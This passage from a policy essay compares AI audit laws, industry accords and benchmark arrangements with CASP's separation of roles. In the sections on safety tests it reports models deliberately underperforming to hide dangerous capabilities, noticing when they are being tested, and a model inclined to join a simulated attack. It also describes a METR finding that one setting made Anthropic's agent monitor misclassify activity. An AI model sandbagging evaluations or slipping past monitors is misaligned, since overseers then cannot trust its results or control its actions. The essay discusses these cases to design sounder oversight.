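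The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI developers to hire an auditor every year to check their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. A safety framework describes how a developer identifies catastrophic risks and what it does about them. The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

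The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, so an audit can show that the company followed its framework without showing that the framework was any good. The Act also does not require outsiders to test the models. The framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and the report on each new model must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer could comply by reporting that they did very little.

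Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. The Act does not specify whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, would count as a financial interest. The developer also chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year, much as Gujarat's polluting plants did before the experiment there. Illinois will collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of administering the Act. The state could also collect the auditors' fees from developers and assign the auditors itself, but the Act does not provide for this.

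Auditors get better access than most evaluators negotiated in 2026. They can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may limit them to reading these materials on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must name the people who worked on the audit, describe their methods and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what it removed.

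The Act leaves unclear whether state officials will see more of the report than the public does. It gives them access to the report "with redactions", but another clause exempts unredacted copies in their possession from public-records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some. If officials see only the redacted version, only the developer and its auditor can tell whether a redaction protected a secret or hid a failure.

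A developer that skips the audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The published report may put more pressure on developers than the fine, particularly if customers and investors read it.

### California's register and its approved verifiers

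California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) reproduce the laws and their earlier drafts, so readers can see which protections legislators removed.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Measuring what a model can do, which is much of METR's work, would probably fall outside this definition.

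An auditor registers by paying a fee and describing its services, certifications and methods. It does not have to pass a test of competence, but the people it assigns to an audit must together have the necessary skills. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor must turn down a client if a financial, business or employment relationship could reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship. Anyone who was responsible for the matter under audit while employed by the client must wait 12 months before auditing it.

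Auditors also may not assess a system or safeguard that they materially helped design. This rule would matter to research organizations that help developers improve their safety methods, as Apollo did when it stress-tested OpenAI's training against scheming, though it is debatable whether such a test counts as helping design the training.

The final version of AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a client while they are working on its audit, but not afterward. An earlier draft would have stopped them from taking one for 12 months after the audit. US securities law is stricter about company accounts. It generally stops an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year.

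Under California's AB 1405, the auditor delivers its report to the client, and no one is required to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Readers of the 2026 evaluations often needed this information, but under the law only the client is sure to get it. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's standards instead of the law's rules on reports and independence.

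California's SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency can suspend or end a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest or a misleading application. The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to the California State Senate website.

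One draft of SB 813 defined such an organization as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses, which closely resembles the European definition. The final criteria drop only the financial part. The company may pay market rates as long as payment does not depend on the result, and the agency must consider whether the organization prevents financial ties from affecting its judgment. An evaluator that earned nearly all its income from one developer might still qualify.

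The agency must also convene working groups on its standards and criteria that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The companies will therefore have some influence over who qualifies to assess them, as CASP's veteran predictors once had over the choice of assessors. Including rivals is sensible because an engineer from one company has little reason to accept a test that favors another, but the engineers might still agree on criteria that are easy for all their companies to meet.

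An early draft also gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for assessment. If a certified model harmed someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Developers now have less reason to seek an assessment, but also less reason to look for the most lenient assessor.

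### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which describes it better than the popular name.

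The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and bring in an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause requiring the external auditor or evaluator to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". As in Illinois, the company decides how these measures are intended to operate.

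Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a testing method. The clauses The Western Journal quotes also do not define independence, set a deadline or require publication. Sending the auditor's findings to independent directors is still better than sending them only to the managers whose work is under review. Directors can overrule managers, but they also have a duty to the company and may not want to publish a finding that would hurt it.

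The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. A new federal law could then replace part of the Illinois one, because Illinois allows a developer to comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent audits. The accord itself would probably not qualify because it doesn't require anything.

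### Standards that evaluators propose

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has also published a standard, AEF-1, on independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. The standard has no legal force, but it could help an evaluator in negotiations, because refusing a condition is easier when other evaluators have agreed to refuse it too. This works only if developers cannot find a capable evaluator outside the group.

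Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their practices with relevant standards. The proposal has four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they work continuously and use methods meant to withstand a developer that is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for the industry and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

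Miles Brundage used to work at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes such audits, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the industry needs them. Grading audits is still a useful idea. Under the Illinois law, a report based on a few weeks of supervised reading could look much like one based on months of access. Readers could tell them apart by the methods section, but a published grade would make the difference obvious.

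### What rotation does in financial audit

Illinois requires its auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and California defers to the accounting profession's code. Both states have borrowed from financial auditing, where the audited company also pays the auditor. Some governments try to limit the dependence this creates by requiring companies to change auditors or lead partners. In the EU, listed companies must normally change audit firms after ten years, although member states may allow longer. In the United States, a company can keep the same firm, but the partner in charge of the audit must change after five years.

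Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms periodically since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that new auditors there worked more hours and charged less in their first year, but later charged higher fees that more than made up for the discount. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later in the auditor's term. A 2016 study of Italy found that auditors became more cautious in the last few years before they had to leave.

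A new auditor has to learn the company, which probably explains the weak start. At least two things could explain the caution at the end. By then auditors know where the problems are, and they know that a competitor will soon go through the same accounts.

Changing only the person in charge may bring some of the benefit at a lower cost. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied this kind of rotation in China, where the audit firm kept its records and most of its staff. They found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Part of the effect may come from auditors expecting somebody else to check their work, as auditors in Gujarat's new system also did.

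These results apply only loosely to AI evaluation. There are enough large accounting firms for a company to replace one, even if the choice is narrow, but a developer that had to change evaluators every few years might soon run out of qualified ones. Accountants also follow detailed common rules, so a new firm can continue the previous firm's work. AI evaluators are still inventing their methods, so changing evaluators would probably cost more than changing auditors did in Italy.

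### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made voluntary commitments to admit embedded evaluators. Both have started doing so, Anthropic with METR and OpenAI with its November pilots.

Embedding evaluators in a company reveals more than testing a finished model just before its release. An evaluator who is there every week can learn where the company keeps its records, notice that a team has switched off a safeguard, and ask about it the same day. METR's investigators might have understood the Hugging Face incident sooner if they had already been familiar with OpenAI's data. A company also finds it harder to prepare for an embedded evaluator than for a scheduled inspection.

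The drawback is that the evaluator has more to lose if the developer ends the arrangement, because it has assigned several people to that developer and perhaps turned down other work. Its staff also eat lunch with the people they assess and may want to work with them later. A fixed term limits these ties, but the developer may be deciding whether to continue while the evaluator is still writing its findings. Apollo will probably be in this position when it writes the second report of its pilot with OpenAI.

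Evaluators can also end up assessing their own advice. An embedded team that finds a gap in a company's monitoring in March and helps design a fix will be judging its own work if it reviews the monitoring again in June. An outsider who visits once a year is less likely to be in this position. Having another organization check the fix would be better than forbidding embedded evaluators to suggest improvements, which would waste much of what they know.

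The public does not necessarily learn more when evaluators get more access. An embedded team sees more confidential material, much of which the developer may have good reasons to keep private. After Anthropic's redactions, for example, readers of METR's October assessment had to rely on METR's reputation more than they would for a test that others could repeat.

On balance, embedding an evaluator in a company seems worthwhile for what it can uncover, provided the company cannot easily punish an unwelcome report. The evaluator's dependence comes mostly from the company's control over access and renewal, and much less from working on site. The company could commit to a term of a year or two that it may not cut short because of a finding. The evaluator could also rotate its staff, as audit firms rotate partners, and keep what it has learned about the company.

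Once the Illinois audits begin, a developer may be tempted to hire its embedded evaluator as its annual auditor, because that team would already know the company. The Act does not prevent this as long as neither has a financial interest in the other. The auditor would then have to assess, among other things, how well the developer uses outside evaluators, including the auditor itself.

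## Has a CASP-like division of roles been tried on general AI systems?

CASP's division of roles has been partly tried on general AI systems. In several public tests of AI models' abilities, outsiders set the problems, but the model's developer kept some control over other parts of the test, for example by hiring the judges or owning the questions. First Proof, a contest in research mathematics, has come closest to CASP's arrangement. All these tests measure ability, whereas METR and Apollo also look for dangerous behavior before a model is released.

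| Test | Who sets the problems | Who runs the model | Who judges | What a developer has controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | The Olympiad | The developer | Olympiad officials, or people the developer hires | The run, and sometimes the judges |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians paid by Epoch AI | The developer or Epoch AI | A program that checks answers | OpenAI owns many of the problems |
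| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | A program | Some of the software around the model |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | The operator | Members of the public, by vote | Which trial versions to release |
| First Proof, since its second batch | Research mathematicians | First Proof | About 30 invited mathematicians | The prompt, or the software around the model |

### Who marked the Olympiad answers?

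The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Officials called coordinators mark the answers to a common scheme. In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Coordinators had marked the model's answers by the same criteria as students' answers, and the announcement included the IMO's confirmation of the score.

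OpenAI claimed the same score but hired its own judges, three former Olympiad medalists who understood the grading system, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the IMO had invited the company to a formal mathematics competition some months earlier. OpenAI had declined because it was working on models that write in ordinary language, and it did not know about the IMO's arrangement with Google. Thang Luong of Google replied that nobody could claim a gold-medal performance without using the Olympiad's own marking guidelines.

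OpenAI's judges probably got the score right. The company posted its solutions publicly, as Google did. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that its author had read some of the posted answers and thought they seemed complete. Olympiad problems have known solutions and many people can check a proof at that level, which makes it harder for a friendly judge to overlook a serious mistake.

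The companies also disagreed about when to announce. OpenAI published its result on a Saturday, just after the closing ceremony, and Google waited until the Monday. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that the IMO board had asked AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI claims it had permission to publish when it did, according to the newsletter The Sizzle. A company that hires its own judges can announce before the official ones finish and get the first headlines.

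Even official marking covers only the answers. Google and OpenAI each ran their own model, so outsiders had to trust their descriptions of the conditions. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a post quoted by The Sizzle, warned against simple comparisons between AI models, or between models and students, when the competing teams chose the test method themselves.

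Two Chinese companies claimed full marks on the 2026 Olympiad, held in Shanghai, a score only seven of the 666 students achieved. One was the social media company RedNote, whose claim Chen (2026) covered on 22 July in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The other was Huawei, with a system called Celia.

It is not clear that the Olympiad officially graded both RedNote's and Huawei's answers. In The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, RedNote said that it had submitted its answers to the organizers for grading and described its score as perfect "under the IMO's official judging process". Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026) also attributes this to RedNote. Neither report includes a confirmation from the Olympiad like the one Google published in 2025, and neither mentions who marked Huawei's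 answers. RedNote's account is plausible, since the Olympiad had graded AI answers the year before, but Huawei's score is only the company's own claim.

The Standard also reports a LinkedIn post in which the investor Deedy Das said he gave the same six problems to four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all scored 42. If he is right, a perfect score no longer distinguishes the leading models, so companies may have less reason to seek official marks.

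### Who owns the FrontierMath problems?

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. A program can check the answers, so bias in marking is less of a concern. The dispute over FrontierMath was about who had paid for the problems and who could see them. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems that form the core of the set. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results.

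In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding until that day. After one of Epoch's contractors complained online that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about OpenAI's role, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized. In a reply reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he wrote that Epoch should have insisted on being open with its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train models on the problems.

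In CASP terms, OpenAI was a competitor that had commissioned the targets and could read most of the answers. It also ran the test whose result it announced. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was legitimate but would not endorse it until Epoch had run its own test, according to All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Group Under Fire for OpenAI Funding Disclosure Delay*.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, because the released model was not the one from December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime. But because of OpenAI's access, outsiders could not rule out that it had trained on the answers. An independent test in December would have settled much of the argument.

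The holdout set is meant to detect misuse of that access. A model trained on the problems its developer can see should do worse on the held-out ones. The check is weak when the holdout is small. Suppose a model gets a quarter of the problems right on 250 visible problems and on 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is √(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50), or about 6.7 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points, so small gains from seeing the answers would go unnoticed.

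Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, with 338 problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI still describes OpenAI as the funder, with exclusive access to a subset, and the benchmark's page now links to a conflict-of-interest statement, so readers can learn of the arrangement before they see a score. Only twelve problems are public, which protects the test but means few people can notice a mistake. CASP publishes most of its answers after each round and then needs new targets, which FrontierMath avoids by keeping most of its problems private.

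### Who chooses the software around the model?

The nonprofit ARC Prize writes puzzles that are easy for people and difficult for AI models. In its third series, ARC-AGI-3, a player must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize keeps the test games hidden and runs commercial models on them itself, so developers don't own the problems or report their own scores. It calls this set "semi-private" because the games pass through the developer's servers, where the model runs, during a test.

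The organizer also has to decide how to connect the model to the game. The software that does this, called a harness, determines what the model sees and how much of its earlier reasoning it keeps. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory.

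ARC Prize chose both harnesses and treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other models. OpenAI designed part of the second harness and wrote in its announcement that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits only the higher score. Both figures are defensible, because the Standard harness gives every model the same help, which suits comparing models, while the second harness is closer to how a customer would use the product with all its features on. CASP groups submit the output of their whole system, including any human judgment, so a CASP ranking is closer to the score from the second harness.

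ARC Prize ran both tests and published both results on the same day, so readers could see that the harness accounted for 37 points. If OpenAI alone had run the tests, it could have published only the 99.9% score.

### Who decides which versions count?

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena, uses the public as judges. A visitor asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one and only then sees the names. The operator turns the votes into a ranking. Like CASP's assessors, the voters are blinded, but some developers could choose which of their results the public saw.

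Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, more than the developers of most openly available models could get. Such data can help a company tune its models to what voters like.

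Testing many versions can raise a score even if all of them are equally good. If 27 equally good versions are tested and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, because the expected maximum of 27 draws from a normal distribution is about two standard errors above the mean. The advantage fades as the released version collects new votes, but the developer has still learned which version voters prefer.

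The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that every developer could submit models for testing and that a company did not wrong the others by submitting more. They also argued that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. This is a reasonable point about what users need from a ranking, but it does not address the statistical objection. Smaller developers also may not have known that private testing was available, or may not have had the staff to use it.

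Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also appear on the site, so they too had a stake in its rankings. They recommended limits on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. CASP already limits entries and publishes every group's scores.

### First Proof and its three batches

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs encrypted for a week while anyone could try AI models on the questions. The organizers did not control how people used the models and did not grade the results. Mathematicians discussed the results on an online forum.

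OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that staff ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. They sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI said that at least five proofs were probably correct, and withdrew its claim about a sixth after the organizers published their commentary. It acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. According to *Nature*, nobody could independently check whether people had helped the models.

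The organizers then set up a nonprofit foundation and changed most of the rules.

| | First batch (February 2026) | Second batch (June 2026) | Third batch (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Human help during the run | Unchecked | None | None |
| Who judged | Anyone, in an online discussion | About 30 invited referees, without system names | 30 invited referees, without system names |
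| Form of the verdict | None | One of four grades | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
| Systems tested | Any | Four | Five |
| Problems the best system solved | At least five, by OpenAI's own estimate | Six or seven | Nine |

For the second batch, 17 mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors had to promise not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. CASP publishes no comparable pledge for its target providers. Contributors also tried the candidate problems on several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using a setting in which the companies kept no copy of the questions. None of those models solved any of the final ten. The scores therefore describe deliberately difficult cases, as with CASP17's search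 for targets that defeat AlphaFold3.

Each entrant had to supply a program that used only publicly available models. The organizers copied it to a fresh computer in their own account, gave it the ten problems and collected what it produced within 24 hours. OpenAI supplied a prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three entries were harnesses from academic teams. Because First Proof ran the programs itself, which CASP does not do, it had better evidence that nobody had helped the models, although the models still ran on the companies' servers.

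The referees met at Harvard in early June. The organizers gave each solution an animal name and assigned it to two or three experts, who rated it essentially flawless or recommended minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. The first two grades counted as a pass. Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass, and one system solved a problem about random processes by a new method that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

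The grades depended heavily on how the organizers defined minor revisions. They told referees to use that grade if they were confident that a specialist could fix an error without anyone checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution could not get a lower grade, however poor its citations. Three solutions to a problem about Möbius bands passed under this rule, although all of them followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz of Brown University without proper credit. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected one of these solutions immediately if a person had submitted it. In the third batch, referees scored attribution separately, so readers can see both scores.

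### Where First Proof's roles still overlap

The four organizers chose the problems, ran the systems and issued the final verdicts. They also knew which system had written each solution, whereas CASP's assessors rank the models before they learn the predictors' names. The organizers based their verdicts on the referees' reports, which they published, so readers can check whether the verdicts follow the referees' recommendations.

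The mathematicians who contributed the problems suggested referees and gave quick opinions on how intricate each solution was, which helped determine how many referees it got. At least one contributor seems to have refereed his own problem. A referee of the Möbius problem wrote that, given the other papers cited, it was "pretty shocking that mine is not", and the missing paper was by Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Like the laboratories that judged predictions of their own RNA structures in CASP16, he had the advantage of knowing the subject better than almost anyone. He also had an interest in whether a solution cited him, although that solution still passed.

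First Proof takes money from companies it tests. It asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it was considering, and received them from Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helps pay for creating problems and judging solutions, including a modest research payment to each referee, but does not pay the organizers. In this respect the donors are closer to the judges than in CASP, where Google DeepMind's gift went to the organizers and not the assessors. The risk of bias is small if referees are paid regardless of their verdicts and don't know whose solutions they are judging. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, but in that case it received the problems.

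### The same problems with different judges

Some of the second batch's entrants later produced something close to the comparison that CASP lacks, in which a different judge assesses work on the same problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a harness built by largely the same University of California, Los Angeles team that had entered the second batch. The paper reports that Ansatz passed all ten problems, whereas First Proof's referees had given the best official entrant six or seven.

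The judge was an AI model inside Ansatz that reviews proofs before the system accepts them. It accepted complete solutions to nine problems, including the one in metric geometry, and the team counted a partial answer to the tenth as a pass. The extra passes cannot be attributed to a lenient judge alone, because Ansatz may well be better than the June entrants. The count also includes continued searches, which the official one-day test did not allow, and it came out four months after the organizers had published the answers. Jiang and colleagues state that results assessed by a model differ from validation by experts.

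An entrant's own count can be lower than the organizers'. *ProofCouncil (2026)*, by the developers of another harness in the second batch, claims six problems judged correct with at most minor revisions. The organizers later announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine in the third batch, two more than before, which implies seven in June. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best result as "six or seven". People can evidently reach different counts from the same published referee reports.

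### What the third batch found

First Proof (2026) reported in October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten problems for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra, queried once per problem, had solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The contest also included Siege, a harness from Anthropic, and Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download. Every solution from Humanize contained major errors.

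Solutions could now score below zero, so that a system would do better to give no answer than a wrong one. CASP16's assessors faced a similar choice over how heavily to penalize a bad model. Negative scores also take the referees' time into account, because an expert can spend hours reading an incorrect proof. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that Siege left some problems unanswered.

Citations had improved but were still uneven. The referees judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A developer announcing its own result would have had little reason to report this.

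Comparing the two batches is a less reliable way to measure progress than the headline suggests. *From Solvers to Research (2026)*, a survey, warns against pooling them into a single success rate because both the problems and the scoring changed. The survey discloses that nine of its authors had helped build a second-batch entrant. First Proof could make the batches easier to compare, as CASP does, by also scoring new results under the previous batch's criteria or by running an older system on the new problems.

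No published plan called a "CASP for AI" seems to go further than First Proof has in practice. First Proof's organizers modeled the judging on journal refereeing, and they cover only mathematics, where experts can agree on whether a proof is correct. In a fourth batch, planned for the first half of January 2027, they intend to test downloadable models separately from the leading companies' systems to find out how the downloadable models fail.

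## Which parts of CASP's arrangement would carry over to frontier AI evaluation?

First Proof could borrow much of CASP's arrangement because proofs can be checked and safely published. Safety evaluations of frontier AI models often have neither advantage. Much of CASP's role separation could still carry over, but some features would need to change, and others depend on conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet.

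| Feature of CASP | What makes it work there | Does frontier AI evaluation meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside problem-setters | Laboratories solve new structures anyway and agree to hold them back | Partly; outsiders can test skills, but not a company's internal practices |
| Separate data office | Every entry is a file that a program can score | Mostly, if developers give the office access to their models |
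| Bar on competing | Enough experts sit out each round | Yes, but shares, contracts and job prospects matter more |
| Identity blinding | Judges see only the output, and there are many entries | Only when people grade a model's output |
| Rotation | The field is large, and permanent staff keep the methods | Not yet; there are few evaluators |
| Assessor discretion | Scores are public, so others can test the assessors' choices | Rarely |
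| Public analysis | The results are harmless, and no competitor can edit them | Partly |

### Four differences between CASP and safety tests

CASP assessors check predictions against the experimental structure. Some AI tests also have a clear answer, such as whether an agent can break into a practice computer system. But a safety evaluation often has to predict how a model will behave later, in situations that nobody has tried. If evaluators find no sign that a model deceives its developer, the model may be honest or the test may be too weak to detect deception.

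*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the test was probably too weak. Anthropic ran automated evaluations on a model called Hacker-Opus to look for unintended goals. The evaluations did not detect a severe problem, although the model showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

Evaluators who test a company's safeguards can create their own answer key, because they know which attacks they made and can check whether the monitor detected them. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitor much less likely to examine it. This kind of test can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't rule out others.

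The second difference is that CASP predictors want high scores, so the organizers can let each group run its own method and only have to prevent cheating. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score suits the developer, which may then be able to release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. A developer that ran the test itself could lower the score by using a poor prompt or giving the model too little time.

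The model might also deliberately underperform. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which models hid dangerous capabilities during evaluations. They also report that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of its training.

Evaluators therefore need to run the model themselves and try hard to bring out its abilities. They should also count the best result any team obtained, because someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one method that works. If a model has a dangerous ability and each team has a 60% chance of finding it, one team would miss it 40% of the time, but two independent teams would both miss it only 16% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if the teams used similar methods, because they would tend to miss the same things.

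The third difference is that CASP now has hundreds of entries, while an evaluation before release usually covers one model. CASP assessors can rank groups by comparing them with the average. A safety evaluator has to decide whether one model is safe enough, and comparing it with other models does not settle this because all of them could be unsafe.

CASP has fewer distinct systems than its list of entrants suggests. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, most groups in the protein complex category used AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold2 for complexes, or AlphaFold3 as their main program. The losing groups can still see the scores and have a reason to look for mistakes, whereas an AI developer's rivals seldom see the evidence behind a safety evaluation.

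CASP can publish its predictions without much risk, but a full record of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack, or of how an agent got past a company's monitoring, could help others do the same. Published test questions may also end up in later models' training data, which spoils them as tests. CASP avoids this by finding new targets for every round.

### Outside problem-setters and a separate data office

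CASP gets its problems cheaply because laboratories determine structures for their own research. The experiment would not have been possible without them, according to *Some of the most interesting CASP11 targets* (2016). AI evaluators usually have to write their own tests, which costs more and means the same people set the problems and judge the answers.

Security research offers the closest parallel to CASP's target providers. Researchers who discover a flaw in a program often report it privately and publish it after the maker has fixed it. Until then, they have a problem whose answer only a few people know, like a laboratory with an unpublished protein structure. They could share the flaw with an evaluator, who would ask an AI agent to find it in an isolated copy of the program.

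A problem of this kind might be usable only once, because the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer could keep a record of the question. Evaluators could turn off data storage, as First Proof's contributors did, but they would have to trust the developer to honor that setting.

Outsiders cannot easily write tests of a company's internal practices, such as whether staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm, because they first need to know how the company works. Embedded evaluators would have to write many of these tests.

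A separate data office should be easier to copy. The duties of CASP's Prediction Center include registering participants, collecting targets and checking the target data, according to *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*. The Center moved from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to the University of California, Davis, in the year after CASP6, and its role stayed essentially the same, which suggests that an office with well-defined duties can change hosts without much disruption.

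An AI scoring office could run an agreed set of tests on every model, store the transcripts, record which model produced each one, and apply published scoring rules. METR did nearly all of this itself when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also wrote the tests. The office would need skilled staff, because a badly run test makes a model look less capable than it is. It would also need access to models before release, which only the developers can give.

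### A wider bar than CASP's

CASP's rule that assessors cannot compete works because many qualified people are willing to sit out a round. Independent AI evaluators already meet this rule, since they do not build frontier models. Their conflicts of interest come from money and careers, which the rule does not cover.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the proposal for graded audits, notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company under audit and that the rest of the team disclose theirs. Excluding every shareholder would probably leave too few people with the necessary skills.

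For some evaluators, commercial ties are a bigger problem than owning shares. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they had announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

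Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. That may train many new evaluators, which the field needs, but it also gives Accenture a strong reason to keep the partnership going. CASP's rule would allow this arrangement, so AI evaluation needs a rule that covers business ties as well.

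### Where identity blinding is possible

CASP's assessors can rank predicted structures without knowing who made them because they work only with the submitted files. An embedded evaluator cannot be blind in this way, and neither can anyone who runs a named model on its developer's servers.

People who grade a model's output could be blinded, however. The scoring office could remove the names from transcripts, give each transcript a code, and mix in some from older models and other developers. A grader who worried about losing a developer's goodwill would not know which transcripts to treat gently. The same method could hide whether a transcript came from before or after the developer claimed to have fixed a problem. Evidence from clinical trials suggests that blinding is most useful when grading is subjective, as it is when deciding whether a model's answer was deceptive or merely wrong.

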